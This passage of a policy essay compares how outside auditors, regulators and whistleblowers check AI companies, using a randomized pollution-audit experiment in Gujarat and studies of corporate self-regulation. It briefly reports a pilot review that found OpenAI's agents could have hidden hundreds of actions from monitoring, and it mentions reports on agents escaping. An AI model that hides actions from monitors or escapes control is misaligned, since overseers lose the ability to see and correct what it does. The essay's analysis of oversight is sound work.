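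| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees, then 35,000 to 52,500 in the second year, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning |

The threat posed by a 20% chance of a repeat measurement grows with the number of plants where an auditor invents readings. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants, each with a separate 20% chance of a check, the chance of facing at least one check would be about 89%.

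Under the usual rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the change did not come merely from bringing in better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the technicians' readings.

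Duflo and colleagues could not test each new rule separately. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings. They did find some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants raise the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers give good reasons to think those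 readings are real.

The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was probably because of how the regulator penalized violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over. A plant slightly over the limit risked little by being reported honestly, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

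The researchers tentatively estimate the extra costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the technicians might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Regulators cannot inspect everything, so they sometimes encourage companies to find and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies follow through, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act.

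Sites were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. A site that promises to police itself to placate a regulator may lose interest once the threat has passed. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

This was an observational study, so sites that volunteered without a threat may have cared more about compliance from the start. Even then, the finding would help a regulator judge whose promises to trust. The companies that most need to improve are the least likely to follow through on a promise to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but cannot replace enforcement.

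### Outside checks on AI companies

By December 2026, the main arrangements for checking AI companies differed widely in how much an outsider could see and what happened next:

| | What the checker can see | Who chooses or pays | What becomes public | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | What the developer or a member of the public reports | No outside checker to pay | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
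| Illinois audits | Records and systems, under access rules in the law | The developer retains the auditor | Audit results, under publication rules in the law | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | Law starts January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| EU evaluations | Documents and the model itself | The European Commission chooses any outside experts | Limited by confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
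| White House accord | Not set by law | The company | Not set by law | None in law | Signed September 2026, voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Not set by law | Not set by law | Not set by law | None in law | Pledged September 2026 by Anthropic and OpenAI |

California's incident reports are still largely the developer's own account. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so developers don't have to report some near misses. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, so state officials can read them but researchers cannot request copies.

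*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a guide, proposed a "trust but verify" approach. An earlier draft of SB 53 required third-party assessments to put that advice into effect, according to the California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*, but the final version did not. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's memo, warns that without strong outside verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. California's response to the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers fits that warning so far, though the state could be investigating privately.

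Unlike the California and New York laws, the Illinois law requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this part of a broader shift away from relying on companies' own documents. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

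But the developer hires the auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual rules. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the work for four more years. A harsh report would put $8 million at risk. A lenient report would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the firm $20 million in other business. The expected loss from leniency is therefore $2 million, so the firm does better by being lenient. If a second auditor repeated enough of the work to raise the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected loss would rise to $10 million, and the firm would do better by reporting honestly.

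A small market could make this problem worse, because an auditor with few possible clients has more to lose by upsetting one. It could also help, since everyone would hear about a bad audit. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but note that recent American history suggests it does not reliably keep reports honest without a regulator. Illinois could address the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from all the developers. Auditors need time to learn how an AI system works, so it would make sense to assign them for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex financial audits.

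In 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of auditors. The register could help companies and regulators find auditors and track complaints about them. But Gujarat already certified its auditors, and they still invented readings when the plants chose and paid them. A register would do more good if the state also checked a sample of each auditor's work and removed auditors whose results failed the check.

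The EU's powers are closer to those of a workplace inspector. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The provider does not choose the evaluator, and the penalties are large enough to matter to a big company. The Californian experiment suggests inspections like these can work, but Cal/OSHA's inspectors were enforcing rules about specific hazards that had been developed over decades. The Commission has to enforce a broad duty to mitigate systemic risk, and it has much less experience of judging whether a provider has done so.

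In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press. The accord relies on the companies' willingness to cooperate because nobody can enforce it in court. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

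Short and Toffel's findings give reasons both to trust and to doubt these promises. Close public and official scrutiny makes the companies more likely to follow through. But OpenAI made its pledge while California was investigating it, so it may have been acting under threat. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had also just had serious failures, although a few months of incidents is not a long record of breaking the law.

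Embedded evaluators could see more than any other outsider, including tests that a company never publishes and models it never releases. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research showed the value of such access when it found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. Whether evaluators change a company's conduct will depend on terms that the pledges leave to the companies. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom the company can remove, has good evidence but cannot independently make the company face consequences for it.

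### What employees can report

Employees often know about a problem before any inspector could. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian before the company met with regulators and failed to mention it. Any of them could have told the regulators. Researchers cannot randomly assign whistleblowers to companies, so cases like this provide much of the evidence about the effect of whistleblowers.

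SB 53 protects any employee of a developer who reports a violation of the Act, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. When the report concerns a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the Act protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a sales engineer found that a model could help customers attack a power grid, and the company had followed its framework exactly, the Act would probably not protect her for reporting it, but it would protect a colleague on the safety team.

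It is unclear who is covered, so an engineer may have to guess whether she is protected before she speaks. The protections also apply only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors, which leaves a considerable gap if a company uses them to test its models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the amendments had weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

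Lawyers also disagree about what an employee can win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and their legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages, which it criticizes, and predicts long, expensive lawsuits over what relief is available. Until a court decides, a cautious employee would have to plan on not receiving those damages.

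That uncertainty matters because staff at successful AI companies can have a lot to lose. Suppose an employee will receive $3 million in shares only if she stays, and she sees a 20% chance that she will lose her job if she reports a danger. Her expected loss is $600,000, and SB 53 offers no reward to offset it. She may still speak up because she thinks it is right, but if a law relies on that motive, most reports will come from people who are unusually brave or already planning to leave.

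SB 53's anonymous internal channel is less risky for an employee to use, although in a small team, a report about an obscure test might still identify its author. The channel's quarterly summaries go to officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The recipients have the power to act on the information, and a director who has read a warning cannot later claim ignorance. But they may also be the people who set the launch date.

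Whistleblowers and auditors can help each other. An auditor who interviews staff in private gives them a chance to report problems, and their tips help the auditor choose which of the company's many records to examine.

### Objections to outside checks

Few people know enough to audit a frontier AI model, and most of them work for AI companies or might want to. For example, by the time the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 by Singer and colleagues appeared, one of its writers had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also give auditors a reason not to offend a future employer. Requiring auditors to wait before working for a company they have audited would help, but it would also make auditing less attractive. Some tasks need only ordinary auditing skills,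 such as checking whether a company finished its tests before it approved a launch and whether the published results match the originals.

Companies also reasonably worry that outsiders could leak trade secrets or details of weak security. A public report on how an agent escaped might teach others to repeat the escape. But an auditor can show the details to a regulator and publish only the conclusions. In Gujarat, audit reports went to the plant and the regulator, and pollution still fell once the reports became more truthful. Secrecy makes the public more dependent on the regulator to read the reports and act on them.

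The tests themselves are a more difficult problem, because nobody has an agreed measurement for loss of control, whereas a technician can measure the particles in smoke and compare the result with a legal limit. An audit can establish only that a company ran its tests properly, so a company can pass with tests that would miss a dangerous model. But AI is easier to check than smoke in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest measurements may differ, while a second evaluator can run the same test on exactly the same version of a model. Repeating a random fifth of a developer's published tests would show whether its reports are accurate, even while researchers disagree about what the tests mean.

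Small companies might not be able to afford an audit. Current laws mostly avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties, including the Illinois audit requirement, to large developers. The Californian workplace inspections are mildly reassuring, because firms with a few dozen workers had no detectable job losses. But an AI audit would take far longer than a workplace inspection, so extending the requirement to small developers would probably cost those companies much more.

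Audits can also go unused. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator considered audit reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, and an industry group went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow them up. New York's bias audits for hiring software had a similar problem. The experiment revived Gujarat's audits by changing who hired the auditor and who checked the readings, without adding new limits on pollution. It worked best on plants that the regulator was already willing to shut down.
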